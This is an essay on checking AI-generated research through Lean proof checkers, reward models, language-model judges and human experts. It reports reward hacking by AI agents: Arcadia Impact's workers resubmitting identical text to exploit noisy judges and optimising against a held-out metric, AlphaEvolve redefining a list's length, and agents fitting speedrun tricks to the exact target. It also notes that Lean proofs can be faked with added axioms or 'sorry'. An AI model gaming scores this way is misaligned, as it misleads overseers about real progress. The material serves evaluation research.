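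The kernel itself has to be correct. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, mentions a soundness bug in the kernel, a flaw that could make it accept a proof of a false statement. Using a second checker with an independently written kernel reduces this risk, because a false proof would have to exploit a flaw in each kernel.

Every proof also rests on axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. Mathematics in Lean normally uses three:

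- Two statements that imply each other are equal.
- When a proof sorts objects into classes, related objects give the same class.
- A proof may pick an element from anything known not to be empty (the axiom of choice).

An agent could cheat by adding an axiom that asserts the theorem, or by leaving a hole in the proof with the keyword "sorry", which Lean permits in unfinished work. A single command exposes both tricks by listing all the axioms behind a theorem, but someone has to run it.

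This does not always happen. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. Xena recommends several tests before anyone relies on AI-written Lean code, and notes that nobody had yet applied them systematically to that release. Three of the papers, all without Lean code, have since been retracted because of a sign error.

### When the formal statement is wrong

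The kernel verifies that a proof establishes the formal statement. People still have to check that this statement is equivalent to the one mathematicians set out to prove, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* points out.

Small slips can change a statement completely. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so subtraction stops at zero and 3 − 5 equals 0. If someone uses these numbers to formalise a claim about ordinary subtraction, Lean will accept a proof that two different numbers can have a difference of zero. Contradictory assumptions are worse, because any conclusion follows from them.

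In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Hansen (2026) documents several cases in which AI systems mistranslated statements or proofs into Lean. The most prominent is OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, which the company published both as a written paper and in Lean. Hansen argues that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. The theorem still holds because the Lean proof is valid, but that proof does not verify the written argument, which is the one people will read and learn from.

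Hansen also shows that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which is the problem of deciding whether a given program ever stops. No algorithm can solve the halting problem in every case, so no automatic translator can be guaranteed to be right on every text. A mathematician can still read a single formal statement and decide whether it is the right translation.

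That reader has far less to check than the whole proof, because the meaning of a theorem depends only on its final statement and the definitions behind it, and the kernel checks the rest. Mathematicians can test a definition by proving that it gives the right answer on familiar examples. They can also prove that a theorem's assumptions are compatible, which rules out a theorem that is true only because it applies to nothing.

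Cole (2026), in *Millennium Prize Problems Status Update*, reports that HumanLean flags mismatches between written proofs and their formal versions in AI-written mathematics, and that a test on nine papers found no errors. Nine papers are too few to show that errors are rare. If one paper in ten had an error, a random nine would contain none about 39% of the time.

### From a pattern to a Lean proof

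Georgiev and colleagues took a problem in finite geometry, about Kakeya sets, from a numerical search to a Lean proof. The problem uses arithmetic on the numbers 0 to p − 1, where p is prime and counting starts again from 0 on reaching p. Points with three such numbers as coordinates form a finite version of space with p³ points. A Kakeya set contains a complete line in every direction, and the problem is to make the set as small as possible.

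AlphaEvolve had to write a single program that built such a set for any suitable prime. The evaluator ran the program on many large primes and averaged the sizes of the resulting sets, adjusted for the size of the space. One construction, for primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, proved that the smallest Kakeya set has at most

p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

points. For p = 5, that is 53 of the 125 points. The best earlier bound had the same first two terms, so the improvement lies entirely in what comes after them.

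The score covered only the primes on which the evaluator had run the program, so Deep Think, a Google system for mathematical reasoning, looked for a formula for the size of the set and a proof that it holds for every prime of this kind. The team compared the formula with the actual sizes for several primes. Agreement gave them some confidence in the proof, though a correct formula can come from a faulty argument. To be certain about one construction, they used AlphaProof, an AI system that writes Lean proofs, to formalise the argument. This succeeded because the argument, though long, was elementary, and mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, already contained everything it needed.

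In four dimensions, Deep Think's proof used elliptic curves, a much more advanced subject, and AlphaProof could not handle it. The numerical comparison could not test the formula for the size either, because the formula included an error term that grows no faster than some constant times p^(3/2), and any finite list of sizes fits such a formula if the constant is large enough. The team had to check the proof by hand, and did the same in five dimensions.

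People also had to judge how new the results were. The four-dimensional construction turned out to be almost the same as one in the literature, although nobody had given AlphaEvolve that paper. For a related problem about Nikodym sets, AlphaEvolve produced a promising construction from complicated surfaces that Deep Think struggled to analyse. The mathematicians replaced these surfaces with simpler ones, added some ideas from probability, and arrived at a better construction. The most valuable thing about AlphaEvolve's candidate was that it was easy to improve, which its evaluator did not measure.

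### Two correct proofs about fluids

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for settling whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. The official problem lists four statements, and proving any one of them solves it. In statements A and B, a smooth flow with no outside force always stays smooth, either in unlimited space (A) or in space that repeats periodically (B). In statements C and D, a flow under some smooth force can break down in the same two settings.

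In September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof of statements C and D of the problem. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to formalise and verify it in Lean. In the proof, the fluid starts at rest and a smooth force acts on it until the solution breaks down. Keeping the force smooth is much of the difficulty. If the formal statement had omitted that condition, a proof could have simply used an infinite force, and Lean would have accepted it even though the theorem was worthless.

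In November, Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a heavily AI-assisted proof that a fluid can break down with no outside force. It computes an approximate solution numerically, then proves that an exact one exists nearby. It also has a Lean version.

Both proofs are correct, but they prove different things. Statements A and C are not opposites, because fluids might break down only when an external force acts on them. OpenAI's proof therefore solved the official problem but left open whether an unforced fluid can break down, which many people would consider the natural question. The November proof answered that too. A proof checker cannot determine which question is more important or which one the prize was meant for.

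People disagreed about this in September. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* treated the outside force as the weak point, and took OpenAI's decision not to claim the prize as a sign that the company doubted its result met the formal criteria. That inference is weak, because OpenAI stated plainly that C and D resolve the problem, and the dispute over credit gave it another reason not to claim the prize. The article also wrongly credited Alpöge and Buckmaster with the unforced result for the related Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. That result was OpenAI's, and theirs was the forced one. Charles Fefferman of Princeton University, who wrote the official description of the problem, told Quanta Magazine that he was thrilled it had been solved.

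The dispute over credit is largely separate from the mathematics. OpenAI began its effort after hearing rumours, which it later traced to Alpöge and Buckmaster. It recognises their priority on the forced Euler result and says neither its researchers nor its agents saw their work before publication. But it cannot rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products helped improve its models. According to Quanta Magazine, Buckmaster's statement appears to suggest that OpenAI may have benefited from their work.

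Both groups also relied heavily on two other mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had built a breakdown out of an infinite series of well-behaved layers, though the combined force was not smooth. Fefferman calls them the heroes of the story. The Lean files would be equally valid no matter who contributed the ideas, so only people can decide who deserves credit. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) describes its process for evaluating the achievement and assigning credit as "deliberately unhurried".

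Results that are equally certain can differ in how well people understand them. Tao's *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) ranks three results from November by how "digested" they are. The proof about unforced Euler flows is readable. The unforced Navier–Stokes paper follows a clear strategy but still needs a professional write-up. The proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, a famous statement about prime numbers, existed only as an enormous Lean file, and mathematicians had begun trying to extract its strategy. A research loop that scored proofs only by whether Lean accepts them would rate all three the same.

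A proof checker also does not test whether a mathematical result describes the physical world. Li (2026), in *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*, argues that passing such a check supports the claim that a candidate meets the stated formal constraints, but does not automatically support any broader scientific claim. The Navier–Stokes equations treat a fluid as continuous, while real fluids consist of molecules, so the proofs do not imply that water can ever move infinitely fast.

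### A checker that corrected the experts

A proof checker can judge correctness better than people can. The classification of finite simple groups is a theorem about symmetry. A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Every finite group breaks down into simple groups, which break down no further. The theorem lists all the finite simple groups, which comprise three infinite families and 26 exceptions called the sporadic groups. About 100 mathematicians proved it in more than 500 articles totaling roughly 15,000 pages.

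Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days to produce a complete Lean version of the classification of finite simple groups, about 43.1 million lines long. The work exposed a flaw in a published argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem, an important part of the classification. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, say they used an alternative route around the flaw. Cook (2026), in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, writes that the theorem is true even though the proof was wrong.

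Experts had therefore accepted a faulty argument for a true theorem. Human referees are prone to this mistake because a gap is easy to miss in a long argument for something they already believe. The kernel rejects an unsupported step even when its conclusion is true.

Nobody needs to read all 43.1 million lines of Lean, but people do have to read the final statement and its definitions of the three families and the 26 sporadic groups. If the definition of one family were loose enough to include every finite simple group, the classification would be trivial, and the kernel would still accept the proof.

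## Reward models and language-model judges

A proof checker can verify that a proof is valid, but no program can test whether an explanation is clear or a research question is worth asking. People can judge these things, but not fast enough to keep up with an automated system that produces hundreds of candidates overnight. Developers therefore use a reward model or a language-model judge instead.

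### How each kind of judge produces a score

The training data for a reward model are usually pairs of answers to the same question, each with a record of which answer a person preferred. The model reads one answer at a time and returns a number, r. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952, turns the difference between two such numbers into a probability:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

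Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by reducing the average over all pairs of

loss = −log P(preferred answer beats rejected answer)

If the preferred answer scores 2 points higher, the formula gives it an 88% chance of winning, and the loss is 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, its chance is 12% and the loss is 2.13. The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to every score changes neither the chance of winning nor the loss.

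The loss contains no information about why people preferred an answer, so a reward model can fit the data by learning an incidental feature. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes one that learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The language model trained on those scores learned to apologise persistently, and did so until the training collapsed.

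A language-model judge needs no preference data. Depending on its prompt, it can compare two answers, score one answer on a scale, or check an answer against each criterion in a list, known as a rubric. A rubric score is usually the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. If three criteria have weights of 5, 3 and 2 and an answer meets the first and last, it scores 0.7. The criteria are much easier to read and edit than what a reward model has learned.

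### The rise and fall of true quality

In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured what happens when a search optimises harder against a reward model. Human labels for so many measurements would have cost too much, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. The team trained smaller proxy models on the gold model's choices between pairs of answers. They then optimised answers against a proxy and used the gold model to check whether the answers had actually improved.

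They optimised in two ways. Best-of-n selection draws n answers from a language model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself so that it gives high-scoring answers more often.

To measure how far either method had gone, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each answer from the optimised model, take the logarithm of how many times likelier that answer has become than it was under the original model. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms. It is zero if nothing has changed, and for best-of-n selection it equals log n − (n − 1)/n. The distance d in their formulas is the square root of the KL divergence. If R is the gain in gold score, they found

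best-of-n selection: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets how quickly quality rises at first, and β sets how strongly the proxy's errors pull it down later. Both depend on the proxy's size and training data. For best-of-n selection, quality peaks at d = α/2β and is back where it started at d = α/β. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the figures are:

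| Answers drawn (n) | KL divergence | Distance d | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0.00 |

The proxy score of the winning answer rises with each row of the table. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1). Distances are not comparable between the two methods, because reinforcement learning moves much further for the same gain.

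The team chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and the formula then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more preference data led to better answers, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Penalizing the model for moving away from the original, a common precaution, had the same effect as stopping early.

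The optimiser's curse cannot explain the fall by itself, since it usually only slows the rise in quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton attribute the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which heavily optimised answers no longer resemble those the proxy was trained on. Collecting new labels and retraining the proxy during optimisation should therefore help. If a developer splits the distance d into k stages and retrains at each, their formula predicts an extra gain of βd log k. Going from one stage to two would help as much as going from ten to twenty.

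The gold model is right by definition, so these curves leave out the errors real labellers make when they prefer an answer that only appears to do what they want.

### What later work confirmed and revised

The same curve appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fitted methods that train a language model directly on the preference pairs well. Correcting for answer length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

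The 2022 experiments did not establish how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the developer allows. Whichever of log M and K is smaller sets the limit, so K should grow only with the logarithm of the data. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by just 40%.

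They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of up to 4 billion. The peak gain grew far more slowly than M or √M. It is less clear whether it follows √(log M) or log M. The two fitted almost equally well for the smallest proxy, and log M fitted slightly better with noisy labels. In the theory, the proxy is the best estimate the data allow, so optimising too hard brings no benefit but does no harm. An actual decline requires a reward model worse than that estimate. The experiments did not use human preferences or train a language model against the proxy.

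Some newer reward models write out their reasoning before giving a score. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that these models consistently do better on validation tests, but that the advantage shrinks and often reverses when a language model is trained against them. A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on answers from a model trained to maximise its scores.

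Language-model judges can produce the same divergence between score and quality. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted biases in a judge by adding a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer had a particular feature, such as self-praise. They tried four biases on each of two tasks. In six of the eight combinations, the score with the bonus kept climbing while the score without it stalled or fell. On a medical benchmark, training with the ordinary judge raised the model's score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the judge that rewarded self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

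The hacking began anywhere from step 68 to step 478. It tended to start sooner when the favoured feature was already more common in good answers, perhaps because rewarding good answers also reinforced the feature. Six cases are too few to be sure of this, but such a bias would be hard to notice early in training, when better answers and exploitation both raise the score.

### Three research runs at Arcadia Impact

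Arcadia Impact, an AI safety organisation, gave Claude agents three alignment research tasks that used the same software but different evaluators. As *automated alignment runs are hard to study* explains, each run has four to six agents and typically lasts about 16 hours. An agent submits a hypothesis with a result, the software scores it on a held-out metric, and the score goes on a leaderboard. Agents can read each other's submissions.

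A run produces a couple of hundred submissions, and their language becomes harder to follow as the run goes on. To find out what the workers were doing, the researchers copied a worker's conversation partway through the run and asked the copy what its goal was and whether it would behave differently without competition. A judge model then compared the worker's stated goal and behaviour with the researcher's intention, on a scale from 0 (the worker pursues only the measurement) to 100 (it pursues only the intended result). A model could lie in these check-ins, and the second question somewhat encourages it to confess, so they are most useful for finding parts of the log that a person should read.

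**A noisy metric.** The first task was to teach a model bundles of concepts, such as red, dog and triangle, so that it could fill in the missing ones when given the rest. The metric was accuracy on held-out data, provided that the model stayed coherent. The check-ins showed that three workers had lost focus, although the score rose steadily and the researcher, who knew the task well, thought that every worker had stayed focused. One had abandoned its own run to copy a competitor. Another had stopped using the public metric and was optimising directly against the held-out one. A third had concluded that the held-out metric was mostly noise, and made more than ten nearly identical submissions in a row to get a lucky score, explaining in its check-in that the "finalist takes the best draw". Arcadia Impact says that none of this spoiled the run as a whole.

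**A saturated metric.** In the second run, the workers had to plant a backdoor in a model, meaning a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers, and make it survive further training. They reached the maximum score immediately. Since they could no longer gain on the leaderboard, they devised harder tests, used them to improve their methods, and found a way to make the backdoor last. Arcadia Impact considers this by far the most successful of the three runs. A rerun with one fewer worker went similarly.

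**Language-model judges.** The third task was to gather evidence for a blog post arguing that Claude had "parasitised" the AI safety community, meaning that researchers were picking up Claude's opinions by talking to it. Language models judged the post. The workers soon noticed that the same text could score 5.75 one time and 3.0 another, so they resubmitted it repeatedly. After about 150 submissions, its contents had barely changed.

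The researchers tried to stop this in three ways:

- They left comments asking the workers to try new things. The workers made slightly larger changes to the wording, saw no improvement and went back to resubmitting.
- They changed the weights in the score. The workers worked out that half of it now came from a model that debated the post, ran debates of their own on local models, and decided that this part was noisy too.
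- They supplied a better starting point, a draft that a researcher had written independently. The workers submitted it, saw that it scored poorly and dropped it.

A rerun used Claude Opus 4.8 instead of Claude Fable 5, lasted 16 hours instead of 6 and had no interventions. The workers again resubmitted identical text. The researcher dismissed this run entirely, although check-ins showed some real work in it. One worker had restarted without its earlier conversation and begun collecting data from the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research. When it lost first place on the leaderboard, it went back to trying to raise its score.

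Arcadia Impact attributes the second run's success to the workers no longer being able to pursue the letter of the task, which freed them to pursue its spirit. That may be right, but the three runs differed in their tasks as well as their evaluators. The workers could test a backdoor more rigorously themselves by trying harder to remove it, while a persuasive blog post has no such obvious test. The third task also fixed its conclusion in advance, and Arcadia Impact acknowledges that the workers may have taken this as a sign that misrepresentation was acceptable. Separating these causes would require running the same task with several evaluators.

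Resubmitting the same text can raise its best score because the judge's scores vary. If the judge's errors are independent and normally distributed, the best of 20 scores will on average be about 1.87 standard deviations above the text's mean score. Scoring every submission 16 times and using the mean would cut that advantage to a quarter. Giving identical text the same score every time would remove it, though a worker could still get a new score by changing a few words.

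### Noise, severity and taste

Judges vary considerably in how repeatable their scores are. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had two small judge models score each answer 50 times. Overall, 44.7% of the variation in scores was noise from the judges, and the rest reflected differences between the answers. If two answers were scored once each and received a 9 and an 8, that was therefore weak evidence that the first was better.

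Larger models can be much more consistent. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) had three of them regrade Thai law essays with random sampling turned off. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement with itself, Claude 4.6 Opus scored 0.998, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.945 and GPT-5.4 Pro 0.877, so turning off sampling did not make grading fully repeatable.

Averaging repeated scores reduces this noise but does not correct a judge's consistent errors. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models mark student essays in Portuguese and English. On the Portuguese essays, which were marked out of 1,000, the harshest and most lenient models differed by 219 points on average. Yet correlations with human marks were similar across the panel, ranging from 0.47 to 0.56.

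A harsh judge does little harm in a research loop if it marks every candidate equally harshly, since the ranking stays the same. Changing the judge in the middle of a run is more serious. In Sunkavalli's study of essay marking, new versions of the same provider's models shifted the average mark by up to 133 points, so switching to a more lenient version could make every later candidate look much better than the earlier ones. Sunkavalli recommends regularly re-marking a fixed set of essays to detect such shifts. A set of 20 was enough to detect four of the five in the study.

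Other biases do change the ranking. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five judges pairs of answers with the same content, one with headings and bullet points and one in plain prose. The bias score, which was the share of verdicts for the formatted answer minus the share for the plain one, ranged from 0.10 for GPT-4o to 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two people who looked at 30 of the pairs chose the formatted answer 57% of the time on average, while four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time.

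Some familiar biases were smaller or less uniform than earlier studies had suggested. The order of the two answers hardly mattered, with a bias of at most 0.04. Three judges favored padded answers, GPT-4o was close to neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favored shorter ones. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the figures may not hold for current judges.

Soumik also compared remedies. One of the best had the judge reason step by step and score separate criteria, once with the answers in each order, and counted differing verdicts as a tie. It raised agreement with human preferences by 11.5 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the highest agreement in the study was only 71%. Since order had so little effect, the second judgment may have helped mainly by exposing uncertain verdicts.

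### Why nine judges can amount to two

A panel of different models might outvote a judge with an unusual bias. This works well when the judges make independent mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. For each question, 100 people had given answers, and Kohli treated the majority's answer as correct.

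A standard formula gives the number of independent votes to which k correlated judges are equivalent:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Here φ was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. However many judges with that correlation joined the panel, it would never be worth more than 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

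The panel was right on 72.0% of the questions and its best member on 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlated errors. But a team may not know which judge is best without human answers to compare them with. Some questions were also ambiguous enough that people disagreed on the answer, so not every counted error was a clear mistake.

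Panels do reduce self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own answers or those of related models. This bias matters in a research loop where the same model writes and grades. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found that a majority vote among five model families reduced the bias but did not eliminate it. Voting can cancel a bias specific to one family, but not one that most families share, such as a bias towards bullet points.

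### What written criteria leave out

Language-model judges can favor their own outputs even when a grade is broken into specific criteria, which should leave less room for taste. Pombal and colleagues found this self-preference with criteria that a program can verify, such as whether an answer contains any commas or whether code passes a particular test. On the coding tests, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to pass its own failing code as failing code from unrelated models. Because 97% of all its verdicts were correct, it made few such errors, but a loop that searches for candidates its judge wrongly accepts would find them.

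On a medical benchmark with more subjective criteria, self-preference moved models' scores by up to 10 points. The effect was stronger for criteria about communication than for those about accuracy.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) distinguish between a rubric failing because the judge misapplies its criteria and failing because the criteria are incomplete, even when the judge applies them correctly. They trained a language model on medical and scientific questions, using either a weak or a strong judge to decide which criteria each answer met. Three stronger models then checked the results.

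At each checkpoint, the team looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to mark as satisfied. In the medical run with the weak judge, all three checking models rejected 39% of these at the start and 65% by the end. With the strong judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, but the strong judge made them less often. For example, they accepted an answer that met half of a two-part criterion, or gave credit for a claim that the answer only implied.

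A better judge did not solve the second problem. The team had the three checking models compare the original model's medical answers with those of the model trained under the strong judge. The checking models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when given the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% without it. The trained model's answers were more complete but longer, less relevant and less accurate. On a seven-point scale, its average rating fell by 0.85 for factual correctness and by 2.91 for conciseness.

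The choice of criteria is a plausible explanation. About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% to being correct or leaving something out. A rubric writer can easily list what a good answer should mention, but not every way an answer might mislead. Mahmoud and colleagues did not test whether changing this balance would fix the problem. The verdicts without a rubric also come from language models, which have their own biases. Many such judges favour longer answers, but these preferred the shorter ones, so that bias does not explain their verdicts.

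Several remedies are under development. One method described in *RubricArmor* (2026) drops a random selection of criteria at each training step. This makes any one criterion harder to exploit, but it cannot add a penalty for false claims if the list never had one. RubricArmor itself tries to repair faulty criteria before training begins, and some paper-writing systems let the reviewer evolve along with the writer.

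## Human scientists as evaluators

People still choose most of the criteria that reward models and language-model judges apply. They usually also pick the question and the metric, decide whether a high-scoring result matters, and decide when to abandon an approach. Researchers often call skill at these decisions "research taste". It comes largely from experience and is hard to write down as criteria, so a research loop usually needs a person to supply it.

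### Mathematicians who revised their own questions

*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* followed 11 mathematicians from universities in the US and Europe who spent three months using AlphaEvolve on problems of their own. They set up more than 2,300 experiments and have published several papers on the results.

The scientists rarely knew at the start exactly what to ask for. Most gave the system a short description of the problem, then reviewed and corrected the starting program and evaluation code it proposed. A typical participant then ran a series of short experiments, changing the setup after each one, before committing to a run of several days.

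One problem was to find a small number of hyperplanes (flat surfaces in a space of many dimensions) that together cut every edge of a figure. AlphaEvolve easily found an obvious solution and then stalled. As in the problem of the touching cylinders, the score gave no credit for coming close, because it only counted hyperplanes. The mathematician suggested partial credit for cutting most of the edges, but warned that cutting 99% of them is a very different problem from cutting them all. Any programmer could have added partial credit, but knowing that it might lead the search towards the wrong kind of solution took mathematical expertise. A member of the AlphaEvolve team proposed combining partial credit with a high penalty for each missed edge.

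Participants also had to notice when a score was false. In one run, AlphaEvolve created a new type of list and redefined what its length meant. Before each experiment, a language model checked for known loopholes and caught many common ones, but others appeared during the runs. The programs were often more than 1,000 lines long, so the mathematicians mostly looked at pictures and at the mathematical objects the programs had built. They also judged whether a run was worth continuing. One mathematician knew that the interesting values lay around −0.5 and saw from the chart that the search would probably never reach them.

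Google DeepMind staff ran this study on their own software. It shows how experts work with such a system, but not how much their revisions improved the results, because nobody tried the same problems without those revisions.

### How much direction an agent needs

*Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes AutoBenchmark, an experiment in which a team at Meta measured how human direction affects one kind of research, building benchmarks. An agent running on Meta's model Muse Spark 1.1 had ten rounds to build a set of ten tasks that AI research agents would find difficult. After each round, Muse Spark and a smaller model, Muse Glimmer, attempted the tasks. Lower scores meant a harder benchmark.

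An agent could lower the solvers' scores by setting impossible tasks, so a language-model judge also checked whether each version was correct, feasible and useful. The next round started from the lowest-scoring version that had passed every check. The judge also caught faults that the scores did not show. In one version, the solvers could read files that gave away the answers, and their high scores made the tasks look merely easy.

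The team varied how much a person told the agent at the start. In one benchmark, each task was to decide whether an author's reply resolves a peer reviewer's objection. The table gives the scores on the best version from each run. The last two models were not used in the loop.

| Human direction | Muse Spark | Muse Glimmer | Nemotron | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 84 | 80 | 98.0 |
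| One sentence | 84.4 | 83.7 | 81 | 83.1 |
| Detailed specification and chosen sources | 43.5 | 51.2 | 39.1 | 65.9 |

The one-sentence brief made little difference to any model except Claude Opus 5, while the detailed one roughly halved Muse Spark's score. The top row comes from a single run in which the agent also chose its own subject, so the fall from 90 to 43.5 may partly reflect the change of topic rather than the added direction. The fall from 84.4 to 43.5 is a fairer comparison because the topic stayed the same. Even then, the detailed brief came with hand-picked source material, so the experiment does not separate the value of the instructions from that of the sources.

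The effect was also weaker for a strong model on another benchmark, which tested whether models could avoid proposing research ideas that had already failed. Claude Opus 5 scored 90.7 on the version with a one-sentence brief and 84.4 on the version with a detailed one. Muse Spark built the benchmarks, attempted them, graded the answers and judged the quality of the tasks, so the evidence that direction made the tasks harder is stronger than the evidence that it made them good.

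In a third benchmark, models had to repair bugs that quietly make AI training worse. After five rounds Muse Spark was still scoring above 92, and the loop seemed to have stalled. Li and colleagues then continued the run in two copies. In one, a person told the agent to use jobs that take several hours, to build tasks from complete source files instead of excerpts, and to test how the repaired code behaves. Muse Spark scored 64.2 on the best version of the benchmark from this copy, and 88.1 on the best version from the copy that continued without advice. This is the best-controlled comparison of the three because both copies had the same topic, sources and history, although there was only one run of each.

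### Brittle gains in the NanoGPT speedrun

People are also needed after scoring, because a gain can be valid under the rules and still be of little use. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a validation loss of 3.28 as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. Contributors have cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes, and in an April note METR (2026) credits four recent records to AI agents. Part of the contest's value is that its techniques can spread. For example, Muon, an optimiser (the rule that updates a model's weights during training) invented for the speedrun, is now widely used.

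In July, METR (2026) reported on six models that had worked on the speedrun, starting from a record of 85.56 seconds set in March. Each run had a budget of up to $10,000 for computing and model fees over five days. Agents had tried to cheat in earlier versions of the task, so METR put the timer and the loss calculation in code the agents could not edit.

The scores still overstated progress, because training times vary from run to run. When METR reran every claimed improvement at least 40 times, the gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared. The real speedup was about 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and about 1% for GPT-5.5.

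METR then asked the speedrun's maintainer, who decides which changes enter the shared code, to review the ten main changes by these two models. Five of them show the range of verdicts:

| Change | Model | Estimated speedup | Maintainer's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load the training data more efficiently | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | Accept, good |
| Shorten the schedule and give the last stage a larger share | Opus 4.8 | 0.6–0.8% | Accept, good |
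| Let the model look back less far in the last stage | Opus 4.8 | 0.6% | Accept, less general |
| Train past the planned end until the loss hits the target | Opus 4.8 | 0.55% | Reject, brittle |
| Stop updating part of the network when the loss is within about 0.001 of the target | GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | Reject, brittle |

Better data loading and freezing part of the network just before the end of a run are rewarded similarly when only time is measured. But the freezing trick depends on the exact target, so it would probably need retuning for a different target or model. The maintainer objected to how closely the agent had fitted the trick to the target of 3.28, not to freezing itself, which can be a reasonable technique late in training.

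The maintainer would have accepted about 70% of the changes. METR estimates that these accounted for roughly 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. Even the acceptable changes mostly adjusted settings, which the maintainer described as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and less useful for other models. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants, mostly combinations of a few settings.

One of the two human contributors METR interviewed usually began by inspecting the trained model for something odd, such as weights that had gone to zero, and then looked for an explanation. One record took about 20 hours of mostly failed exploration and then 3 to 5 hours of tuning. One of the two contributors said the bottleneck was ideas, not computing power.

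METR used these interviews and a language model's estimates to put the cost of a 1% speedup at very roughly $2,500 of human labour. At that rate, a person could have matched Opus 4.8's improvement for less than $4,000, well under the run's $10,000 limit. The comparison is uncertain because METR's software probably wasted a lot of computing time and contributors may have forgotten some of the hours they spent.

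Newer models do better at the part of this work that a program can score. On the contest's separate optimiser track, Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* ranks each model by its best validated run. By its measure, Claude Fable 5 closed 81.7% of the gap and Opus 4.8 closed 39.4%.

### Two open questions, graded by the people who asked them

The maintainer had a metric to start from, but many research questions have none. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on such questions in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, a study led from Princeton University. They gave an agent the central question from each of two unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors to grade its answers as they would a submission to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. In this method, which they call shadow evaluation, the agent cannot look up the answer, and the graders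 have spent months on the same problem.

The first question was whether researchers can split a language model's personality into separate traits and control each one by changing the model's weights. The second was how to build an alarm for TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. The alarm should sound when new data differ from the old in a way that makes TabPFN less accurate, but not when the difference is harmless.

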